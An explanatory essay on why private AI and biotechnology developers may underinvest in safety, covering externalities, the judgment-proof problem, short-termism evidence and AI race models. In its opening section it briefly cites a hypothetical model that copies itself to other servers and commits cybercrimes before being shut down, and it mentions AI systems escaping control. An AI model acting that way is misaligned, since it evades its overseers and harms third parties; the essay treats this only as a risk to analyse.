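# Why private developers of AI and biotechnology may underinvest in safety, and what could change their incentives

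## What does underinvesting in safety mean?

A company underinvests in safety when it spends less on preventing harm than would be worthwhile if it counted everyone's losses as well as its own. Economists developed the idea by studying cases such as firms that pollute a neighbourhood and drivers who might hit a pedestrian. It matters for private developers of powerful AI systems and biotechnology because a severe failure could hurt many people who never bought their products.

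In AI, the products are frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train some of the best known. In biotechnology, manufacturers make synthetic DNA to the sequence a customer sends them, and other firms sell benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Scientists use this DNA to engineer organisms, some of which can reproduce outside the laboratory. Researchers also design new molecules using AI models trained on biological data, such as gene and protein sequences. The two industries increasingly share the danger that someone will misuse biology. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from an international group of experts that frontier models are getting better at tasks such as pathogen design, which lowers the expertise such misuse requires.

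Most failures of these products are small. A chatbot gives bad advice, or a strand of DNA arrives with an error in it, and the customer complains. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, distinguishes these from catastrophes, which are rare, sudden accidents that cost more than $100 million. He also distinguishes harm to customers from harm to third parties. One of his examples is a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. A careless developer might go for decades without such an accident. When one came, the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and most of it would fall on outsiders. There may also be no precedent to learn from, since nobody has a record of AI systems escaping control or engineered pathogens getting loose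 that compares to the centuries of house fires insurers can count.

### External harm and the efficient level of safety

An externality, or external harm, is harm to people who are neither a company's owners nor its customers. For example, faulty brakes endanger the driver, who paid for the car and may choose another make next time. They also cause external harm when they injure pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase.

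The socially efficient level of safety spending minimizes the combined cost of precautions and expected harm, including harm to people outside the company. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes this total as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h is the harm an accident does. Until spending reaches the efficient level, each extra dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and beyond that level it prevents less. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* gives the example of a precaution that costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 harm by 3 percentage points. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $3,000 of expected loss.

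An example with invented numbers shows how a developer can underinvest in safety. Suppose the developer can commission up to three outside audits of a new model, at $1 million each. An accident would do $1 billion of damage, and the developer would pay a fifth of it.

| Audit | Cost | Fall in the chance of an accident | Expected harm prevented | Part the company would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
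| First | $1 million | 1 percentage point | $10 million | $2 million |
| Second | $1 million | 0.3 points | $3 million | $0.6 million |
| Third | $1 million | 0.05 points | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |

Two audits would be best for society, but a company that looks only at its own losses buys one. It underinvests by skipping the second. A third audit would make the model safer still, but it would cost twice what it saves, so skipping it is not underinvestment. Some risk is efficient, so we can't conclude that a company spent too little on safety just because its product isn't perfectly safe.

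Visible caution is also weak evidence that a firm invests enough in safety. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that decide how much AI to deploy when a security breach is possible. In that model, a firm that fears its own losses can deploy less AI than it would in a world without risk, but still more than is good for society, because outsiders bear part of the damage.

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, used the marginal rule to estimate the efficient level of spending on reducing the chance that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. In the baseline case, where the risk is 1 per cent over a decade and spending can remove at most half of it, the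 efficient level is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. That spending reduces the risk only to 0.67 per cent, because removing the last third of the removable risk would cost more than it is worth.

The optimal level of spending depends heavily on the assumptions. Across 10 million simulations, Jones found an average optimum of 8.1 per cent of GDP, but the optimum was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety work removes, so I would not rely on any single figure. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he cannot give the right number, only that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". This judgement is about society's total spending and leaves open how much of it companies should pay.

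Expert opinion supports this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists to imagine that companies and governments had put cost-effective safeguards in place. They expected all 24 risks in the study to become less severe. This implies that, in their view, some cost-effective precautions are still not being taken.

### Why companies make safe products at all

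Companies in most industries spend heavily on safety without moral appeals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) attributes this to pressure from customers, liability law and regulation. The paper, written while all three worked at OpenAI, argues that these pressures are weaker for AI companies.

Customers give developers a reason to invest in safety because they pay less for products they know to be dangerous. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a car without functioning brakes, which people wouldn't pay much for. According to Shavell, if buyers understood the risks perfectly, their willingness to pay would give the seller the right incentive even without the courts. But a buyer can't inspect a neural network for hidden faults any more than an airline passenger can check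 the flight software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor way to learn about irreversible failures. And a well-informed buyer may still not care about harm to somebody else. When a court uses a biased program to assess defendants before trial, the court is the customer, but the program's errors harm the defendants. Synthetic DNA presents a similar problem, since a laboratory that orders a strand gains little from the seller's checks on other people's orders.

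Trout is more confident that customers reward safety. Anyone can look up how often the leading chatbots make things up, and a developer that solved the problem would win a lot of business, so developers work hard on it. I think that is right, and it narrows the claim that developers underinvest in safety. Customers push AI companies to prevent frequent failures that affect the customers themselves, but push much less for them to prevent rare disasters that harm other people.

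Liability law is supposed to make companies take harm to strangers into account. If a court makes a company pay in full for every accident it causes, the company's own costs become x + p(x)h, the same sum society wants to minimise, so self-interest leads it to invest the efficient amount in safety. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI companies will pay in full. Some harms are too diffuse to pin on one firm, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online. Others could be too large for the company or its insurer to cover. The company is then "judgment-proof" and has no reason to fear the part of the damages it could never pay. People not yet born cannot sue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists much the same problems and adds harms that arrive late or that nobody can trace to their source.

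Regulators can forbid companies to skimp on safety or fine them for doing so. Askell and colleagues point out that developers struggle to predict how their models will fail and that regulators know less than developers do, so rules may be too strict or too lax. Companies can also move to another country, and the technology changes faster than the rules. In 2019, they found few laws aimed at AI. Legislatures have passed some since, but developers and regulators still have trouble predicting how models will fail.

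Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't race one another to sell untested drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that in older industries the three pressures together have raised the minimum level of safety that any firm can get away with. This fits a finding in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which experts judged that the people most exposed to AI's risks are mostly not those responsible for managing them. Other dangerous industries have the same split, but they address it with mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a public that tolerates little risk.

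The argument so far assumes that companies care only about profit, which makes it a pessimistic case. Founders and employees often care a good deal about how their products affect people. Askell and colleagues say they don't believe the assumption, and warn that repeating it too often may help make it true.

### Safety research as a public good

Some of a company's safety spending produces knowledge, which can be a public good. Economists use that term for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep others from using. If a laboratory discovers how to detect deception in a model and publishes the method, its competitors can use it immediately. The laboratory pays the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so it will tend to do less of this research than society would want, even if its managers are sensible.

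That description fits only some safety research. A company can keep a finding secret, and some research improves the product enough to pay for itself. Trout's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Firms have refined this method extensively and still rely on it. He expects the shortage in exploratory work, such as the search for designs that are safe from the start, where the costs come early, success is uncertain and the results spread easily. This is an inference from how research works in other industries, since nobody has directly measured the shortfall for AI safety.

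For AI companies, this research mainly takes computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that initially uses 45 per cent of its chips to serve paying customers, 50 per cent for research to make models more capable, and 5 per cent for research to make them safer. More safety research therefore means fewer chips for customers or slower progress on capabilities. Safety findings accumulate and reduce every later danger, so early research is worth more than late research. The model has only one developer. If rivals could read the findings, some of the later protection would go to companies that gave up nothing for it.

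A developer may also underinvest in safety when the people harmed are its own paying customers, the businesses that build on its model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) assumes that extra safety training by the developer helps all of these businesses, while training by any one of them helps only that business. The developer negotiates an access fee with each business. Because the fees return only part of the value its safety training creates, the developer may stop that training too soon. The analysis covers everyday errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice, but not catastrophes.

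### Harm to outsiders, short horizons and competition

People often explain unsafe development with the single word "race". That runs together three causes which can each operate without the others.

Even a developer with no rivals, whose owners plan for the next hundred years, would spend too little on safety if strangers bore most of the damage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this effect in a model with two developers, each of which would lose an amount D if AI caused a catastrophe. The developer about to deploy weighs the prize against its own D, while society would weigh it against 2D, so the developer deploys too early even when it counts its own loss in full. Although the model includes a rival, this gap arises because the leader ignores the other party's loss. The gap would be the same if the other party were a bystander, as nearly all of the world's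 eight billion people are.

Short-termism can lead a company to underinvest in safety even when an accident would destroy only its own property. It means giving the future less weight than the company's owners would if they were fully informed. It differs from discounting, in which owners who know the facts simply prefer money sooner. Managers may neglect a danger to the company, for example, if they expect to leave in three years and investors judge them on quarterly results. Trout cites John Downer, who has written on catastrophic technologies, for the view that organisations rarely hold anyone to account for preventing very rare accidents, because careers and earnings reports cover much shorter periods.

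Competition can discourage caution, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses competition separately from external harm. Researchers have built mathematical models of the choice between speed and safety in a race. Askell and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, because every company might prefer that all of them took more care, but none wants to be the only one that does. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, including trust. Competition can also encourage safety, because firms will compete on it where buyers want it and can see it.

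The causes often occur together. A young AI company that loses money each month, needs fast growth to keep its investors and could injure millions of strangers has all three. Each cause still needs a different remedy, and the remedies benefit different people. Shareholders gain when managers stop neglecting the company's future. Rivals may gain from a common rule that binds them all, such as a limit on the speed of development or a safety standard. But if the rivals wrote the rule to suit themselves, they would choose the level of safety that is best for them, without accounting for the harm to strangers.

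## Would a company without rivals still spend too little?

Suppose only one company in the world can train advanced AI, so it can take as long as it likes over safety. The company is worth $800 billion. Its engineers propose a safeguard that costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000.

Society should want the safeguard, because it costs $1 billion and prevents $2.5 billion in expected harm (one two-thousandth of $5 trillion). But if the company fails, its owners can lose only their shares, worth $800 billion, because the law does not let victims claim their houses and savings. The safeguard therefore saves the owners only $0.4 billion in expected losses (one two-thousandth of $800 billion), so a company that considers only its owners' money won't pay $1 billion for it.

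Even $0.4 billion is a high estimate, because it assumes that the disaster would certainly destroy the company, through damages, lost customers or closure by the government. If the company had an even chance of surviving unharmed, perhaps because nobody could prove which model was at fault, its gain would fall to $0.2 billion.

A bigger company would underinvest less. One worth $2 trillion would just break even on this safeguard. But it would still turn down an equally effective one that cost $2 billion, even though society should want that one too. A company would spend as much as society should want only if it had as much to lose as everyone put together.

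### A company cannot lose more than it has

The company in this example is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects safety, starting with a person who has $30,000 and might cause an accident that costs $100,000. A court can order the person to pay the full amount but can collect only $30,000, so the person has no more reason to fear this accident than one that costs $30,000.

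Society wants to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, so it should keep adding care until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x)h = 1. Under strict liability, an injurer must pay for any accident it causes, but if its assets y are smaller than h, it can lose only y. If it is indifferent to risk as such, it therefore minimises x + p(x)y and stops at −p′(x)y = 1. This is too little care, because each dollar of care saves the injurer less than it saves society. Shavell proved that care rises with the injurer's assets, and that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all.

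With the numbers above, y is $0.8 trillion and h is $5 trillion. The company stops spending when its last dollar prevents $6.25 of expected harm, so it skips every safety measure that would prevent between $1 and $6.25 of expected harm per dollar.

The same limit affects whether a company enters a dangerous business. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company counts only the $100 million it could lose, so it may build a plant whose risks outweigh its benefits and then run it with too little care. Similarly, asking only whether an AI developer tests its models well enough can miss whether it should have trained them.

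The shortfall in care can be smaller if courts apply a negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it was careless. Suppose the disaster has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening without the safeguard and a 0.15 per cent chance with it. Under strict liability, buying the safeguard saves the company $0.4 billion in expected damages, as before. Under negligence, buying it frees the company from damages altogether, which saves 0.2 per cent of $800 billion, or $1.6 billion, so the company buys it. This works only if the court knows that a careful company would have bought the safeguard. Shavell's model assumes the court does, which is a strong assumption for a new technology. Negligence also doesn't discourage a company from entering the business, because a careful company pays nothing for the harm it still causes.

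There is some dispute about whether strict liability or negligence leads to more care. Shavell assumed that care takes effort but doesn't reduce the injurer's assets, and found more care under negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reworks the analysis for care that costs money and finds more care under strict liability. Victims can't collect money already spent on care, so care is slightly cheaper for an injurer who expects to go bankrupt. The discount is tiny for rare disasters. If the chance of disaster is 0.15 per cent, it takes about $1.5 million off the price of a $1 billion safeguard, far too little to change the company's decision.

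Companies do seem to respond to the limit in practice. In 1998 the US Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's toxic waste. Until then, lower courts in some parts of the country had held parents liable fairly broadly, while parents elsewhere already had strong protection. Akey and Appel (2019), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two kinds of area before and after the change. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their ground emissions by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others, and cut their efforts to reduce pollution in the production process by about 15 to 17 per cent. Output did not rise, so higher production doesn't explain the extra pollution. The changes were concentrated in the subsidiaries closest to insolvency, which fits the judgment-proof argument.

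Texas made it harder for oil and gas firms to escape their liabilities through bankruptcy by requiring insurance. Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that small firms' environmental records then improved substantially and that these firms produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

Both studies concern pollution, which happens often enough for researchers to count cases. They are good evidence that companies take less care when they can avoid paying for the damage they cause. But we can't infer from them how large the effect would be for a disaster whose damages exceed the wealth of even the biggest companies.

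### Patience alone does not close the gap

The example so far assumes the disaster could happen tomorrow. If it is 15 years away, the safeguard is worth less to the company today, because companies discount future gains, counting a future dollar as worth less than a present one. They usually discount at their cost of capital, the return that investors demand for putting money into the company. If that is 10 per cent a year, the company divides its $0.4 billion by 1.10 fifteen times, which leaves about $96 million. Governments often use lower rates when they weigh public costs and benefits. At 2 per cent, the safeguard is still worth about $1.9 billion to society.

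The table separates the effect of the discount rate from the effect of the company's limited losses. The safeguard costs $1 billion in every case.

| When the disaster would happen | Value if only the company's $800 billion counts | Value if everyone's $5 trillion counts |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $400 million | $2.5 billion |
| In 15 years, discounted at 2% | $297 million | $1.86 billion |
| In 15 years, discounted at 10% | $96 million | $598 million |

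Even a company that valued a dollar in 15 years as highly as a dollar today would value the safeguard at only $400 million, so more patience would not lead it to buy. But society should buy the safeguard at any discount rate below about 6.3 per cent.

Mark Roe, who teaches law at Harvard, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022) that a factory can leak toxins into the groundwater year after year as part of a sound long-term plan, provided the harm falls on someone else. He thinks the long duration makes this worse. Longer-term shareholders therefore won't necessarily fix pollution and other corporate harms, though people often blame these on impatience. A government that makes the same mistake will try to lengthen investors' horizons, for instance by taxing share trading, and the leak will continue.

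Even if a government somehow made the company bear the whole $5 trillion loss, at a 10 per cent discount rate the company would value the safeguard at $598 million and still turn it down (bottom right of the table). Making the company pay for all the harm may therefore not be enough either when the disaster is distant.

This result depends on the 10 per cent rate, which is probably too high for a safeguard. The cost of capital includes a reward for ordinary business risk, but a safeguard, like insurance, pays off when business is at its worst. At 5 per cent, a company that bore the whole loss would value the safeguard at $1.2 billion and buy it, but a company that bore only its own loss would value it at $192 million and would not buy it.

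Discounting at 10 per cent is not short-termism if the owners really want a 10 per cent return. A short-termist manager might act as if the rate were 20 per cent, which would reduce the company's gain from the safeguard from $96 million to $26 million. The company would refuse a $1 billion safeguard at either rate. But if a safeguard that did the same job cost $50 million, the owners would want it and the manager would reject it. Short-termism therefore does harm only when a precaution is worth its cost to the company itself.

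### Do managers neglect the future?

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) describes how managers could have a reason to neglect the future even if investors are rational. Managers care about today's share price as well as the company's long-run value. Investors can see how much a company invests, but not how much it should invest. If a manager drops a worthwhile project, this year's profits rise, and investors may mistake the saving for good performance.

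Accounting rules make some spending especially tempting to cut. An American company that builds a factory spreads the cost over many years, but it must subtract research spending from its profits immediately (Terry, 2023, *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*). Much safety work consists of research, testing and salaries, so a manager can improve this quarter's profits by cutting it. The temptation should be strongest at publicly traded AI developers.

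The best-known evidence comes from Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, who surveyed 401 senior financial executives in late 2003 and interviewed another 20 at length. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), they reported that 78 per cent would give up some economic value in exchange for smoother profits. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), they reported what executives said they would do if profits looked likely to miss a target. 80 per cent would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3 per cent would delay a new project even at some cost to the company's value.

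In one question, the executives had to imagine that their company's cost of capital was 12 per cent and that a new project offered a 16 per cent return at no extra risk, so they should all have wanted it. If the project would leave profits exactly at the level stock-market analysts had forecast, the average chance of going ahead was 80 per cent. If the same project would push profits ten cents a share below the forecast, the chance fell to 59 per cent.

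The interviews suggest why. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Another described a prominent company that had plenty of capital but took on only two of its four very valuable long-term projects because the finance chief was worried about the next few quarters.

Still, the survey answers mostly describe what executives say they would do. Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and their companies were larger and more profitable than average. Graham and colleagues also point out that the executives may be choosing sensibly. If investors severely punish a company for missing a forecast by a few cents, sacrificing some long-run value to meet the forecast could be the better choice. The survey is convincing evidence that managers feel this pressure and that many would give in to it, but it doesn't measure how much value companies lose as a result.

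Researchers have found signs of the same behaviour in data on workplace injuries, which is about as close as this literature comes to studying safety spending. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the business professors Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel report that companies which met or just beat analysts' forecasts had injury rates about 12 per cent higher than other companies. The study covered 868 firms and more than 35,000 annual records from individual workplaces, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Injuries went together with cuts in discretionary spending and with higher output per worker, so companies probably spent too little on training and supervision and pushed people to work faster. The link was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in workers'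 compensation, which suggests that managers are less likely to overlook safety when accidents add to their costs.

But stock-market attention does not always work against safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight is weak. Managers at these companies are also more likely to discuss safety when they present their results. Perhaps analysts' questions improve safety while the targets they set harm it. In either case, these injuries could be seen and counted, unlike a disaster that hasn't happened.

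If the stock market makes managers impatient, companies outside it should invest more. Asker and colleagues tested this by comparing more than 400,000 yearly records of private American firms from 2001 to 2011 with those of similar listed companies. The private firms invested substantially more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly when opportunities improved. The difference disappeared where share prices didn't react to news about profits, as you would expect if managers of listed companies were investing less to please the market.

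The test assumes that private firms face less short-term pressure. This is reasonable for most firms in the sample, because the owner often runs the business. It is less obviously true of a private AI company that has to persuade investors to put in more money every year. Such a company could have no quarterly forecasts to meet and still need to show quick progress before its next funding round.

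#### The missing cancer trials

Biotechnology provides striking evidence that private companies avoid projects with distant payoffs. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied clinical trials of cancer treatments from 1973 to 2011. A company usually has to show that a new cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes little time if the patients are already close to death but may take many years if their cancer is at an early stage. A private company paid for a 3-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for early prostate cancer.

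The pattern holds across cancers. The researchers found nearly 12,000 trials open to patients whose cancer had spread through the body, about 10 per cent of whom survive for five years. They found just over 6,000 for patients whose cancer was still confined to one place, about 70 per cent of whom survive that long, and fewer than 500 that aimed to prevent cancer.

A shortage of good ideas for treating early cancers is unlikely to explain why companies run fewer trials for them. Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, a measure that gives results sooner than survival does. Trials for these cancers don't have to run until survival is known, and companies did not neglect the patients who live longer. Even a government that cared about everyone equally would prefer quick results to slow ones, so the researchers also compared private trials with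 public ones. Both became rarer as the wait for results grew, but private trials fell off significantly faster. The researchers estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life, worth some $89 billion, because of the delays.

This is strong evidence of underinvestment but weaker evidence of short-termism. A US patent lasts 20 years, and companies generally apply for one before their trials begin, so an 18-year trial uses up nearly all the time in which the company could have charged a high price. Even a very patient company would avoid such a project, because the benefit would go mainly to patients and to makers of cheap copies. Budish and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of patents from impatience. If patents explain most of the result, the missing trials resemble the case of the $1 billion safeguard, where even a perfectly patient company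 does too little because most of the benefit goes to other people.

#### The case against short-termism

Roe argues in *How Big Is the Problem of Stock-Market-Driven Short-Termism?* that people have greatly exaggerated the market's impatience. In 2020, investors valued Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft together at several trillion dollars, far more than their current profits could justify. Seven of the ten largest biotechnology companies to join the stock market in 2019 had no approved drug, yet the ten raised more than $1.95 billion. When Covid-19 struck, analysts expected company profits to fall by more than 40 per cent in the second quarter of 2020, but share prices recovered and ended the year at a record high, presumably because investors were looking past the pandemic. Corporate research spending has also been rising as a share of the American economy, while government research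 spending has shrunk.

Roe adds that if a big firm abandons a profitable long-term project out of impatience, a venture capital fund or a more patient rival can take it up.

This evidence makes it hard to believe that investors care only about the next quarter, and AI companies with large losses and enormous valuations fit Roe's picture very well. The evidence doesn't rule out smaller distortions of the kind Graham and colleagues describe, since investors can value distant profits while managers still trim budgets to meet a forecast. Roe's point about other firms stepping in applies much better to profits than to safety. An investor who sees a neglected drug can develop and sell it, but has nothing to sell to the millions of people who would be safer if someone did the security work that an AI developer had neglected.

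Later research supports a middle position. Terry used data on about 1,500 American firms from 1990 to 2018 to compare companies whose profits just met analysts' forecasts with companies that just missed. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at the companies that just met their forecasts, and they later obtained fewer new patents. Their top executives earned 3.6 per cent more and were less likely to leave in the following year. Terry notes that the comparison doesn't prove the forecasts caused the slower growth, but the bunching of profits just above the forecast is hard to explain otherwise. Companies can also find the money in other ways. Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2023), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effect of Short-Termism*, found that companies that just met their forecasts were increasing the gap between their prices and their costs faster than those that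 just missed.

Terry then asked why owners accept this. In his model, managers like research because it makes their company bigger and more prestigious, so they do more than is good for shareholders. Pressure to meet profit targets restrains them and raises the value of the average firm by about 1 per cent. But research also benefits other companies and consumers, so the resulting cut in research lowers social welfare by about 1 per cent.

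If that is right, well-informed owners would choose some of what people call short-termism. A reform that gave managers more freedom from shareholders could do society some good, but shareholders would have no reason to want it. Managers also might not use that freedom for safety, since in this model they like spending that makes the company bigger.

No one in this literature has measured how much companies spend on preventing catastrophes. There is good evidence that managers cut useful spending to meet profit targets, but much weaker evidence that companies generally ignore the distant future. A case for regulating AI developers doesn't depend on that second claim.

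### Wouldn't the developers die too?

Some people think the argument about outsiders fails for the worst risks. An AI that killed everyone would also kill its developers, their children and their shareholders, so a rational developer who understood the danger would have a strong incentive to avoid it. On this view, the real problem is that nobody can predict what AI will do, so developers may act unwisely.

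The objection is correct for large and obvious dangers. A safeguard that lowered the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points would save the company $80 billion in expectation, even without counting the value people place on staying alive. Any sane owner would pay $1 billion for it.

The problem arises with small reductions in risk. If the disaster is extinction, the original safeguard improves each person's chance of survival by one in 2,000. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so that improvement is worth $5,000 to each person, or $50 million in total to the employees of a company with 10,000 staff. Together with the owners' $0.4 billion, this is still well short of $1 billion.

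A very rich founder might value survival more highly. Suppose he owns a tenth of the company. His share of the cost is $100 million, and his shares gain $40 million in expected value. He therefore pays a net $60 million for a one in 2,000 better chance of staying alive, which makes sense only if he values his life at $120 billion or more. If each of the roughly eight billion people outside the company would pay just $50 for the same improvement, the safeguard would be worth $400 billion to them. The founder's fear of death gives him some reason to pay for the safeguard, but his decision leaves out the benefit to everyone else, which is nearly all of the total.

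People accept dangerous jobs for a modest rise in pay, so a founder who expects to become one of the richest people in history may also accept a risk that most people would refuse. His neighbours face the same risk without the fortune. They may still gain from new medicines or cheaper services, and developers don't capture all of those benefits, just as they don't bear all of the harm. When a precaution delays a useful product, the benefits lost to outsiders should therefore count too. This doesn't weaken the case for the $1 billion safeguard, which costs only money.

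Developers would survive most catastrophes they might cause. A cyberattack that shut down power grids or a pathogen that killed one person in a thousand could do trillions of dollars of damage, but the people running the responsible company would very probably live through it. Their personal stake in preventing such a disaster is hardly larger than anyone else's.

A developer that sincerely believes a disaster is impossible won't spend money to prevent it, even if it would have to pay for all the harm. But a company also decides how hard to look for dangers. A $1 billion research programme that lowered the chance of disaster by one in 2,000, by finding a flaw in time to fix it, would be worth as little to the company as the safeguard was. Some of a company's ignorance is therefore a result of underinvestment, because it has too little to gain from finding out.

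## What does competition add?

Even a monopolist spends too little on safety when most of the damage would fall on people outside the company. Economists use race models to study the extra pressure from rivals. In these models, competitors choose between speed and safety, and a prize goes to whoever finishes first or is in the lead.

The effect of competition is the difference between how separate companies behave and how the same companies would behave under a single owner. That owner would still ignore harm to outsiders, but it would gain nothing when one of its companies beat another to market. It would also consider the losses to all its companies if one of them caused a disaster. In most race models, separate companies take risks that this owner would refuse, and they end up worse off as a result, even leaving aside harm to outsiders.

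### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

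The larger μ is, the more skill matters. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution makes up only a tenth of the largest possible gap in skill. If μ is 0.1, skill hardly matters and the most reckless team usually wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

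Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the team's expected gain is εse/μ. Its own AI also becomes more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en. With five teams, each counts only a fifth of the danger it creates, because it has only a one-in-five chance of winning.

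The table applies the model's formulas to a case where μ is 2 and e is 1.

| Whose capability the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Less hostile teams take fewer risks. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, the figure in the top row falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

Surprisingly, knowing more about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is known, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so two evenly matched teams take almost no precautions. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, have to choose one level of safety whether the race is close or not. Armstrong and colleagues found that this ignorance is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability or knowing everyone's. They also found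 that knowing everyone's can be safer than knowing only one's own when skill matters little and enmity between teams is low.

Each team in this model chooses once and cannot react to the others, so the model describes a final sprint better than a contest that lasts for years.

### How much delay will a racing developer accept?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asked how much a month's delay would have to improve safety before a developer accepted it. The model covers the "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers chooses x, the share of its computing power that goes to making its AI more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

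More capability research brings the finishing date forward. Gan writes τ(x) for the number of months a lab saves per unit of extra research. Hazard builds up over the whole period to a total of H(x), and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A total hazard of 0.12 means a chance of about 11 per cent, and 1.39 means 75 per cent.

Delay lowers the hazard by giving safety research more time, so labs know more about how to control each dangerous level of capability when they reach it. It also raises the hazard, because labs spend more months at each level. V(x) = H′(x)/τ(x) is the net hazard that one more month of delay removes. If safety research produced no new knowledge, V would be negative and even a single owner would hurry.

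Four more symbols describe why labs hurry:

- r is the monthly discount rate.
- Π is the commercial prize for leading the market, and B is what each lab is worth without it.
- π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the whole industry's value.
- κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ.

Now suppose all the labs are level, and one considers speeding up enough to finish a month earlier. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin them all, but each lab causes only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so speeding up adds V/N. In return, the lab gains r by finishing sooner, and its chance of winning the prize rises by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). To compare this increase with the other terms, we multiply it by the prize Π and divide by the lab's expected worth, Π/N + B, which gives κ(N−1)π/N.

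The lab keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gain, so V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition for a race:

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

A racing lab refuses any delay that removes less hazard than this. A common rule, which sets the same x for every lab, needs only V = r. Because all the labs move together under the rule, the whole hazard counts in the decision, and some lab gets the prize at any speed.

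Gan's main case has three labs, with r at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. This κ means that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Nr is 0.75 per cent and κ(N−1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent. Adding these, a racing lab wants each month of delay to remove about 8.3 per cent (a hazard of 0.083), which is 33 times the 0.25 per cent that would be enough under a common rule.

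| | Hazard a month of delay must remove | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the hazard it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

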